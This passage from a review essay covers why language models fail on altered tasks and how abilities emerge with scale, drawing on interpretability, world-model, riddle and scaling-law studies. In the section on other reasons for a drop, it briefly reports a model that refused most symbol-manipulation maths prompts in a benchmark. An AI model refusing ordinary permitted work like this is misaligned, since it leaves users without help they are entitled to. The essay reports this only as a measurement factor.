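### Is the fault in the routing?

Both studies suggest that models don't fail just because they have too few arithmetic rules. If a model multiplies two numbers correctly in code, it has some way to multiply them. Naganna and colleagues showed that the same neurons can produce the right answer in the other format. They conclude that the failures come from how active these neurons are, not from the model using a different circuit.

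The repair reveals less about the error than its success rate suggests. Copying the neurons' activity from a run that was about to produce 158 is nearly the same as copying the answer itself, because the neurons are in the later layers. The repair shows that these neurons can determine the answer in either format, but not why their activity was wrong in the failed run.

Faulty routing is one likely reason, since the attention heads may bring numbers to the final position less reliably from a word problem than from a plain sum. Another is that the model has no good rule for turning "cuarenta y cuatro" into 44. That would also be a missing rule, but one for reading numbers rather than adding them. Competing rules in earlier layers could also be disturbing the shared neurons. This remains possible because copying the neurons' activity would override any such interference.

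A more decisive experiment would copy only the activity that carries the two numbers to the final position, and leave the later neurons to compute the answer. If the model then answered correctly, the fault would have to be in how it reads or routes the numbers. Naganna and colleagues did not test the attention heads, and they leave routing to later work. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why overlap predicts success, and that their method identifies which neurons a question uses but not what those neurons compute.

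Researchers also can't use this method on questions that a model gets wrong in every format, because they need a successful run to copy activity from. Those are the questions where a missing arithmetic rule is most likely.

### Circuits that avoid the model's errors

If a circuit explains how a model behaves, it should reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on circuits that researchers had found by hand or with automated methods. In the paper's main example, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with a name. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara". The model chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences.

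For each circuit, the researchers replaced the rest of the model's activity with averages. The four circuits gave the same answer as the model in 97.3% to 99.5% of the cases it got right, but in only 11.4% to 41.7% of the cases it got wrong. Since there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error gives the right answer. As with the brackets, a part of the model was therefore slightly more accurate than the whole, in this case the circuit of 26 attention heads that researchers had worked out by hand.

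This hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. So the similarly high faithfulness of Llama3-8B's arithmetic circuit is no evidence that the circuit explains the model's errors. Some of those errors may come from neurons outside the circuit.

Close calls don't explain the gap in this task. Errors could be harder to reproduce if they tend to be close calls, which even a small inaccuracy in the circuit could reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the errors with right answers that were equally close. The hand-built circuit still reproduced 94.9% of those right answers and 14.8% of the errors.

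To find out what was missing, the researchers searched for attention heads that would make the circuit reproduce more of the model's errors. They added heads at 63 combinations of head and position, then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences. It reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

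The added heads also show how an irrelevant word can cause an error. The object should not affect who receives it, but information about it can disturb heads that normally keep the model from repeating the subject's name, and later heads then copy the wrong name. The added heads had made the circuit reproduce an error in 137 cases. When the researchers gave these heads the information they would have read from "snack" instead of from the original object, the circuit chose the right name in 107 of those cases. This error involves both a competing influence and faulty routing, so strictly dividing the two would be misleading.

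In some other tasks, the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers that a circuit reproduced was smaller. On hard multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma-2 2B's connections reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones. Errors made up 38% of the examples the researchers used to build it, so a lack of errors doesn't explain the difference. For Llama-3.1 8B on the same test, the gap disappeared in at least one circuit when they compared right and wrong answers for which the model's choice was equally close. In a task about Python function descriptions, one circuit reproduced slightly more of the errors (69.4%) than of the right answers (65.6%).

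Subtraction is the closest of these tests to the work on heuristics. Llama-3.1 8B got 944 questions right and 56 wrong, and average faithfulness was almost perfect across circuit sizes. But the right answers dominate that average, as they did in the name task. When Zhang and colleagues tried to match the errors with right answers that were equally close, they could match only 20, too few to establish that subtraction circuits explain subtraction errors.

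### A task with known intermediate steps

In large language models, researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, removed this uncertainty by training small networks on an artificial game. Each board has five slots, and only the total in the first slot matters. A total of 12 or less is low, 24 or more is high, and anything in between is neutral. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict the probabilities for the next board:

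| Hidden mode | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| On | 25% | 25% | 50% |

To predict correctly, the network has to identify the current board's category and keep track of the mode from earlier boards. Its average error was tiny, but Tsiokos also tested it on specially constructed sequences of boards, and in the worst cases its probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points. That is the difference between the two rows of the table, so on those sequences the network was predicting roughly as if the opposite mode were in effect.

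Many errors came from boards near the boundaries between categories. Tsiokos tested three networks that differed only in their random starting points and training examples. They misclassified 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible boards. Over 90% of the misclassified boards had totals of 11 to 13 or 23 to 25, although fewer than 4% of all possible boards do. In similar networks, a probe could read the total in the first slot with 97% to 98% accuracy. The networks had thus learned the total, but not precisely enough near the boundaries.

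Some of the errors were clearly due to routing. Tsiokos trained more networks to report the totals as well as predict the next board. At first, the reported totals did not feed into the prediction, and three networks misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. When Tsiokos fed the totals into the prediction, the numbers fell to 117, 43 and 39. The format of the totals also mattered. Networks given the exact totals misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when each possible value had its own input, but 317, 121 and 10 when the totals were given as fractions.

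Partial learning of the totals did not explain every failure. Tsiokos examined 42 sequences on which the networks failed. In 20 of them the network had misread the current board, and in three it had carried information forward incorrectly. The other 19 remain unexplained. Some networks still failed parts of the reliability test even when given the exact totals.

These networks have only about 40,000 parameters and, unlike today's language models, read their input step by step. Tsiokos also didn't look for individual heuristics in them. The experiment is still the most direct evidence that a network can compute what it needs but fail because the result doesn't reach the place where it makes the prediction.

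### How far can heuristics predict errors?

Together, these studies suggest that a model often has the relevant rules even when it answers incorrectly. In several cases, researchers recovered the right answer from components or activity already in the model. The failures depended on how strongly the components contributed, what else influenced the answer and whether the right information arrived. Someone with a complete list of a model's heuristics would still need to know all of this to predict its errors.

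The patchwork explanation therefore predicts failures in advance only moderately well. The lookahead heuristic does so for one kind of sum. Whether the digit circuit engages predicts many failures, but checking this requires running the model on each question, and the model's own uncertainty is often a better predictor. None of these studies derives a model's errors across a whole task from its individual rules.

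The explanation does better when researchers test whether changing the mechanism changes the failures. Strengthening reliable attention heads, copying activity from a successful run and connecting a computed total to the prediction each corrected wrong answers. But researchers could make these repairs only because they already knew the right answers or had a successful run to copy. The language models tested are also all much weaker than the current leading ones, and most of the experiments covered a single step of computation.

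The results on different formats have the most immediate consequence for evaluating models. Llama-3.2-1B would seem unable to do most multiplications if it were tested only in symbols, but fairly good at them if it were tested only in code. Failure in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and success in one format is weak evidence that it would succeed in another.

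## Why do models fail when a familiar task is changed?

Llama-3.2-1B multiplied much better when the same problems were written as code, so even a small change to a familiar task can determine whether a model succeeds. The patchwork explanation predicts such failures because training corrects a rule only when it contributes to an error on a training example. Each rule therefore becomes reliable on the kinds of input that occur in training, but not necessarily on others.

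Suppose a model that gives driving directions has two rules. One favours the turn that points towards the destination, and the other favours the turn that most often follows the last few turns. On ordinary routes the rules nearly always agree, so training does little to teach the model which to follow when they disagree. A road closure may make them disagree, and the model then follows the stronger rule, even if no street leads that way.

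A general algorithm that makes occasional random errors should fail differently, because its errors depend on the number of steps and not on how familiar the task is. A driver who has a correct map but misreads it once in about 3,500 turns will get 99% of 35-turn routes right. If detours lengthen the routes to 100 turns, the driver will still get about 97% of them right.

A patchwork of heuristics doesn't have to fail every time a task changes, because its rules overlap. When researchers switched off a rule in Llama3-8B, the model still got about two thirds of the affected sums right. Accuracy should drop sharply only when many rules fail together. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four smaller models, whose accuracy declined gently under mild and moderate changes to the questions, then fell steeply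 at the most severe level. However, that level included questions with impossible premises, so the steep fall may partly reflect a tendency to answer every question.

### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied models trained only on routes through Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after randomly changing the street lengths, and a third from 91 million random walks.

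All three models gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new pairs of starting points and destinations. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Valid moves are weak evidence that a model has learned the map, because a model can make them while knowing almost nothing about it. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random makes a valid move in over 99% of positions, because the columns are seldom full.

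The researchers therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained on noisy shortest routes 0.05 and the one trained on random walks 0.50.

They also forced the models to take detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination within 100 turns. The table shows how many routes were still valid.

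| Training routes | No detours | 1% per turn | 10% per turn | 50% per turn | 75% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

If a typical route has 35 turns, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn means that about 30% of routes will have at least one. The model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 30 percentage points less often, so a single detour may have been enough to invalidate most of the routes that had one. Random slips can't explain this drop, because they would leave about 97% of routes valid even at 100 turns.

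The model trained on random walks did much better, but it also seemed to have a poor map. Vafa and colleagues collected its directions for 6,400 pairs of places and used them to reconstruct its street map. Some of the streets ran in impossible directions and crossed above other streets. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's internal map was incoherent.

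### A good map and a lost taxi

The main objection to that conclusion, as to all such tests, is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the models and found that the one trained on random walks had a very good map. At 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position correctly from the model's activity at least 90% of the time. Given an intersection and a legal move, a probe identified the next intersection 89% of the time.

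To test whether the model used this map, they also replaced the position it had encoded with a different one. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the model then usually made the right move for the new position.

The model failed because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for a wrong one can be stronger. The true position's signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary routes met both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the routes for the map-drawing test.

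When Beckmann and colleagues continuously strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of ordinary routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a severe detour test, the share of routes that reached the destination rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of the position therefore explains much of the failure on ordinary routes, but perhaps less of it after many detours.

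The control map had ruled out random errors, but these errors clustered in situations that training had hardly covered. A general method with a component that works only in familiar conditions is therefore a third possibility, besides a patchwork and an algorithm with random errors.

The models trained on shortest routes are better candidates for a patchwork of heuristics. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 13% of intersections in one model and 17% in the other. Both models still had a working internal compass, which pointed to the destination with a typical error of about 25 degrees. A model that combined this compass with turns learned from common routes would do well until it met a detour, although the researchers did not identify such rules. The detour test separated the weaker models from the better one, but the map-drawing test led to the wrong explanation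 for the better one's errors.

### Orbits without gravity

A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model that predicts planetary orbits also learns the law of gravity. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

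Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the model further to predict this force, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance and one of the masses. In every sample, the same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

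Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had learned separate heuristics for separate tasks. But the five formulas are weak evidence for five separate rules, because a formula search will also return a formula when the predictions are merely poor. The evidence is stronger that predicting orbits almost perfectly did not help the model apply the right law of force.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the original study encoded positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more related than any others. Even after training, the model represented a circular orbit as a blurred cloud of points, from which it could not have calculated distances accurately.

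Liu and colleagues trained new models on simpler orbits, giving them the coordinates as ordinary numbers with random noise added. A model that could use 100 past positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When a model could use only the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The first model's method resembles that of Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the second's resembles that of Newton, who explained them by forces.

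Fitting an ellipse is also a general method, and it predicted orbits more accurately in these experiments. A model that fits ellipses could therefore fail a test of forces without being a patchwork of heuristics. Liu and colleagues found the relevant quantities in the models' activity but did not show that the models use them. Still, their results make failure on a new task weaker evidence that a model relied on heuristics for the old one.

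### Why easy boards were harder

Bhatia's 15-puzzle model is a cleaner test of whether random slips explain the failures, since slips should cause the most failures on long solutions. The model solved one board in 88 moves but failed on boards that needed one move or none. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on well-scrambled boards and dropped steeply on easier ones, the reverse of what Bhatia would expect from a human learner.

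The failures depend on how rare a board was in training, not on how difficult it is. Of the 10.5 trillion possible boards, one is solved and two are one move from being solved. A million random training boards had about a one in 3.5 million chance of including any of these three.

Both a patchwork of heuristics and a sound procedure that always starts as if the board were scrambled could fail like this. Adding a few easy boards to the training data could help tell them apart. If the model then solved easy boards of every kind, it probably already had a general procedure and lacked only a way to start partway through. If it improved only on boards similar to the added ones, a patchwork would be more likely.

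### Riddles without a trick

Language models have read far more than one kind of puzzle, so it is harder to know what is unfamiliar to them. Researchers therefore often alter a detail of a well-known problem so that the answer changes. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick.

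| | Genuine riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all run without extended reasoning. About 91% of their errors on the altered riddles came from treating a literal question as a trick question. The wording may have encouraged this, because the altered riddles still include a question about how something is possible. But people who read the same wording usually answered literally, and the scoring accepted any other logically valid answer.

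Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model remembered the riddles, by giving it the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely to solve the altered version. A general weakness at riddles would have lowered both scores. The result fits *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), in which McCoy and colleagues had argued that models tend to fall back on the patterns most common in their training data.

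Moving an altered problem to a new setting can also help show whether a model fails because it recalls the original or because it can't solve the altered version. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on well-known puzzles that had been changed to make them trivial. Models often gave the solution to the original puzzle, and even reasoning models did so about a fifth of the time. Every model did better when the researchers put the same trivial problem in a different story, so the models could solve more of these problems than their first scores suggested. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports similar errors by eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles.

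Repeating a remembered solution is closer to using a lookup table than a patchwork of heuristics. Errors on questions that aren't altered versions of a famous one are better evidence of competing rules. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about whether to walk or drive to a nearby place such as a car wash. Walking usually makes sense for a short trip, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Models averaged 40% on questions with such hidden physical constraints. The paper attributes the errors to a common pattern that overrides what the models could otherwise work out, but it infers this from the answers alone.

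### Sentences that make no sense

Researchers can change how familiar a sentence's content is while keeping its grammatical structure the same. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote 360 sentences with up to six nested clauses. "The cat that the dog chased meowed," for example, has one. Half the sentences describe plausible events, and the other half swap actions between people, animals or vehicles, so that a doctor might deliver mail. A model that works out the grammar should do equally well on both kinds.

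The table shows how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered easy questions about who did what.

| Nested clauses | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without written reasoning, the gap grew from 4 points to 38 as the sentences became more complex. A model that guesses from meaning when it loses track of the grammar would produce this pattern. With reasoning, the gap at six clauses shrank to 3 points. On medium questions, however, reasoning raised both scores and widened the gap from almost zero to 13 points.

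The implausible sentences may also be harder to read because they contain more verb phrases such as "neighed at" and "trumpeted at", which can make it less clear where one clause ends. But this difficulty can't explain why, on questions about the consequences of someone's involvement, models without reasoning got 20.4% right for implausible sentences and 14.8% for plausible ones. That result suggests that familiar associations led them to wrong answers.

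Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 people, who showed no consistent effect of plausibility. But the comparison used only one sentence of each kind at each level, which is too few to establish a difference between people and models.

### Other reasons for a drop

A model may fail on a changed problem simply because the new version is harder. GSM-Symbolic (2024) made 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems from a public test, changing the names and numbers. Accuracy fell across the 25 models tested, and the paper took this as a sign that models lack genuine reasoning.

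Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and once the researchers allowed for this, the change remained significant for four of the eight. The test therefore can't support a general claim about how models reason, although with only 100 original problems it could have missed real changes in accuracy.

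For the remaining models, the causes seemed to differ. One did better when it had to start its answer by listing the known quantities, so it may have had trouble keeping track of them. For two others, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except copied patterns. They tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

A model may also have seen the original problems and their answers. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what 684 short programs do. GPT-5.2 got 99.1% right with the inputs from a public benchmark, but about 80% with changed inputs. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the changed inputs, so they can't have been much harder for every model. GPT-5.2's score may have dropped because it had memorized the public answers, or because it uses rules that work only on typical inputs. A test with new programs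 as well as new inputs would help to distinguish these explanations.

Sometimes the model doesn't attempt the problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranged the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, which refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Counting refusals as wrong answers would make this look like a collapse in mathematical ability. Gemini had trouble reading one of the rearrangements. Its score fell from 99% to 65% when the same text ran vertically instead of horizontally, so these errors are little evidence of weak mathematics.

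Models can also fail because an answer is long, since each step is another chance to make a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of discs between pegs, takes 255 moves with eight discs, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve it only 77% of the time. With 15 discs, the solution takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, that is over 300,000 tokens, which might exceed the model's output limit.

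*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models failed at similar points even when the prompt gave them the algorithm. This is consistent with models making slips as they carry out the steps, which a description of the method would not prevent. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi and failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Researchers can test for slips by recording where the first wrong move occurs, and for output limits by asking for a program that prints the moves.

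### Which old failures have gone?

Some failures have disappeared when models wrote programs to do part of the work. In the tests by Długosz and colleagues, larger numbers no longer significantly lowered accuracy when models wrote a program and a computer ran it. In September 2026, Math Misery?'s *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* gave Claude Fable 5.1 a number maze with 90 cells to fill. The model wrote a program in C and returned a valid solution. This was a single trial, but it illustrates how a model can get a general algorithm by writing one. The model still has to translate the puzzle's rules into code correctly, but the program does the searching.

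Written reasoning improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance on nested sentences, as Madhusudan and colleagues found by comparing the same model with reasoning on and off. It probably helped because the model could work out the clauses one at a time. This method is more general, but the gap on medium questions shows that meaning still affected the model's answers.

The route-finding models give the clearest evidence that more varied training helps when a task changes. Two models had the same design and 1.5 billion parameters each, but one was trained on noisy shortest routes and the other on random walks. With detours at half the turns, the shortest-route model produced no valid routes, while 97% of the random-walk model's routes were valid. The random-walk model also learned from three times as many routes, so the number of routes may have mattered as well as their variety.

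The cause is usually unclear for the leading commercial models. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on rearranged mathematics problems, which may be because it has better general methods or because its training included similar rearrangements. A test can distinguish these explanations only if the changes are new to the model, and outsiders seldom know what its training data contained.

Newer models are still sensitive to changes in a task. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten of them on longer agentic tasks, changing one thing at a time. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the unchanged tasks of one benchmark, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much when the tasks changed. With only 25 tasks, the exact ratio is uncertain, and the scores alone don't show why Qwen3.8-Max was more fragile.

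## Can a patchwork produce sudden jumps in ability?

A small change to a task can make a model's accuracy collapse. Making a model larger sometimes makes its accuracy jump, which is called an emergent ability. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

This is puzzling because the same models' average prediction error is easy to predict. Researchers usually measure the error on a token as its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one given 99% has a loss of 0.01. As models grow, their average loss over a large amount of text falls roughly as a power law, so making a model ten times larger always cuts the reducible part of the loss by about the same percentage.

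Heuristics don't obviously solve the puzzle. If a model's abilities consist of many narrow rules, each new rule should make only a small difference.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the smooth curve is an average over many sudden gains. It assumes that skills come in discrete units, which a model either has or lacks. It also assumes that models learn the most useful skills first, so a larger model gets further down the same list, and that the frequencies with which text requires these skills follow a power law.

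In the simplest version, predicting each token takes exactly one skill. If we number the skills from the most to the least common, the probability that a random token needs skill *k* is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all skills, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the average loss is *b* on tokens whose skill the model lacks and *a* on tokens whose skill it has. After the model has learned the first *n* skills, its average loss is

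L_n = a + (b − a) Σ_(k>n) p_k

For large *n*, an integral closely approximates the sum:

Σ_(k>n) k^(−(α+1)) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^(−(α+1)) dk = n^(−α) / α

The loss that remains above the minimum is therefore

L_n − a ≈ [(b − a) / (α ζ(α+1))] n^(−α)

This is a power law in the number of skills, although the model learns each skill all at once.

The table shows this for α = 1, assuming a loss of 1 on tokens that require a skill the model lacks and 0 on all other tokens.

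| Skills learned | Share of tokens that need the newest skill | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 0.392 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 0.240 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 0.00061 |

Once the model has learned ten skills, each tenfold increase in that number cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth. When the model learns the 100th skill, it goes from failing every task that needs this skill to solving them all. But its average loss falls by only 0.00006, too little to notice on the curve. A benchmark that tested only this skill would show a jump.

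Michaud and colleagues then assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. A model with *N* parameters can therefore hold a number of skills proportional to *N*, and the remaining loss falls as N^(−α). They also assume that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill. If that minimum is 1,000, the 10th skill in the table takes about 164,000 training examples and the 100th about 16.4 million, so learning ten times as many skills takes 100 times as much data. In general, the loss falls with the number of examples *D* as D^(−α/(α+1)).

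The theory is compatible with a patchwork but doesn't require one, because a skill in this sense can be a narrow rule, a single fact or a complete algorithm.

### Do language models learn in steps?

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on 500 artificial puzzles. Each puzzle gave a small network 100 binary digits, and the answer depended on whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. A marker identified the puzzle but not the positions. Some puzzles were much more common than others, with α set to 0.4. On a typical puzzle, the network made no progress for a while and then improved suddenly, but its average loss over all puzzles followed a power law.

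The experiment shows that hundreds of jumps can add up to a smooth curve, but not that language works the same way, because the researchers built separate skills and power-law frequencies into the data.

Michaud and colleagues then studied seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary). The average loss of the six smaller models fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083. At that rate, halving the loss requires a model about 4,200 times larger. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at a single size, as the theory predicts, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They explain this by assuming that these tokens draw on several skills.

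That explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because any smooth curve can be described as the sum of enough small steps. Michaud and colleagues call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption, and they accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also trained only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

To estimate how common different skills are, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose predictions seemed to depend on the same parameters. One group consisted of numbers that continue a sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. The difference is within their estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2, but that uncertainty is so large that the test could hardly have failed. Learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining loss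 by about 17% at an exponent of −1.08 and by about 42% at −1.24.

Wang, Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026). They tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss. Most of the drop in a token's loss was concentrated in one period. These drops had similar shapes whether they came early or late, and the number of tokens learned at each stage fell roughly as a power law. From only the times of the drops and their average shape, the researchers could reconstruct how fast the total loss fell as training time, data or model size increased.

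This reconstruction is weaker evidence than it may seem, because curves that fit each token well will also add up to roughly the right total. An S-shaped curve can show only one drop, so it would show a token that improved in several steps as having one broad drop. This may be why Wang and colleagues found single drops where Michaud and colleagues found several.

An intervention provides stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues identified texts with many tokens that a model usually learns between training steps 2,000 and 3,800, then gave a model more of these texts during that period. Its loss on separate text fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. It is therefore useful for training to know when a model learns a token, whether or not the learning is truly discrete.

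*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the theory to explain why a more expressive type of network improves faster with scale, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for cases where text is scarce. Both papers assume that skills are discrete and do not test that assumption.

### What decides when a skill appears?

In the quantization model, the order of learning depends only on how often each skill is useful. Michaud and colleagues point out that one could then forecast an ability by estimating how often it helps to predict the training text. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory usually treats skills as independent, though some may build on others. It adds that the skills researchers extract from a trained model often make little sense to people.

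Learning one skill can affect when a network learns another, even if the two are independent. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two unrelated puzzles, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare puzzle took only about twice as long to learn, not ten times as long, as it would have if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. Fast progress on it began just after the network had finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect.

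They explain it as competition. Each training step can change the network only so much, and the skill with the strongest learning signal determines most of the change. If *u*ᵢ is the part of skill *i* that the network has yet to learn, and *p*ᵢ is the skill's frequency, a simplified version of their equation is

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ

where η is the overall speed of learning. At the start, with frequencies of 10 to 1, the common skill gets 91% of the learning and the rare one 9%. By the time the network has learned 99% of the common skill, the rare one gets 86%. An ability can thus start to improve quickly because the model has finished learning something unrelated.

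The layers of a network can also make learning abrupt. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) represent the strength of a skill as the product of two adjustable numbers, much as a signal in a real network passes through several layers. Each number grows faster as the other gets larger, so strength rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. A skill that starts at 1% of full strength reaches 10%, then 55%, then 93% after equal periods. After they set the model's speed using one skill, it correctly predicted when a small network would learn several others, so the sudden jumps were predictable in this simple case.

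Jumps can also occur when skills build on one another. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) propose in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* that the time a network needs to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p. Here *p* is how often examples require the skill, and κ is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network already knows. Learning one skill can therefore lower κ for another, so the network learns it sooner.

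Minniti and colleagues tested their theory on 32 puzzles, each combining a part of its own with a part that all the puzzles shared. In half the cases, a puzzle's own part was enough to determine the answer, and in the other half the network needed both parts. On one puzzle, the network learned the puzzle's own part and then stopped improving, because it could only guess in the cases that needed both. When it learned the shared part, its loss on the puzzle dropped sharply. They have not tested the theory on natural language or on large language models.

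### Ten steps in a row

Ability can jump even when a model learns gradually. Suppose a task takes ten independent steps, and the model must get every one right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Success rate per step | Average number of correct steps | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
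| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 98% | 9.8 | 82% |

If a task takes ten independent steps and all must be right, improving from 50% to 60% per step raises the success rate for the whole task only from 0.1% to 0.6%, while improving from 90% to 98% raises it from 35% to 82%. Small tests exaggerate the contrast. On a test with 100 such tasks, a model that gets 60% of steps right has a 55% chance of completing none, in which case it would seem to lack the ability.

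A patchwork could easily produce this kind of jump. As a model learns more rules, it gradually becomes more reliable at each step of a task, so long tasks go from nearly impossible to fairly easy within a narrow range of model sizes. Models improved abruptly in 2026 at breaking into computer networks, which also takes many steps in sequence.

The calculation is only a rough guide to real tasks. A model that corrects its mistakes will do better than p¹⁰, and its success rate will rise less steeply. If one step is much harder than the others, success on the whole task will mostly depend on that step.

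### How much depends on the scoring?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They reason that if a model's loss on each token of an answer is ℓ, it gets that token right with probability e^(−ℓ), and it gets all *L* tokens right with probability of about e^(−Lℓ). When the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the success rate rises from 61% to 90% on single tokens and from 8% to 61% on five-token answers.

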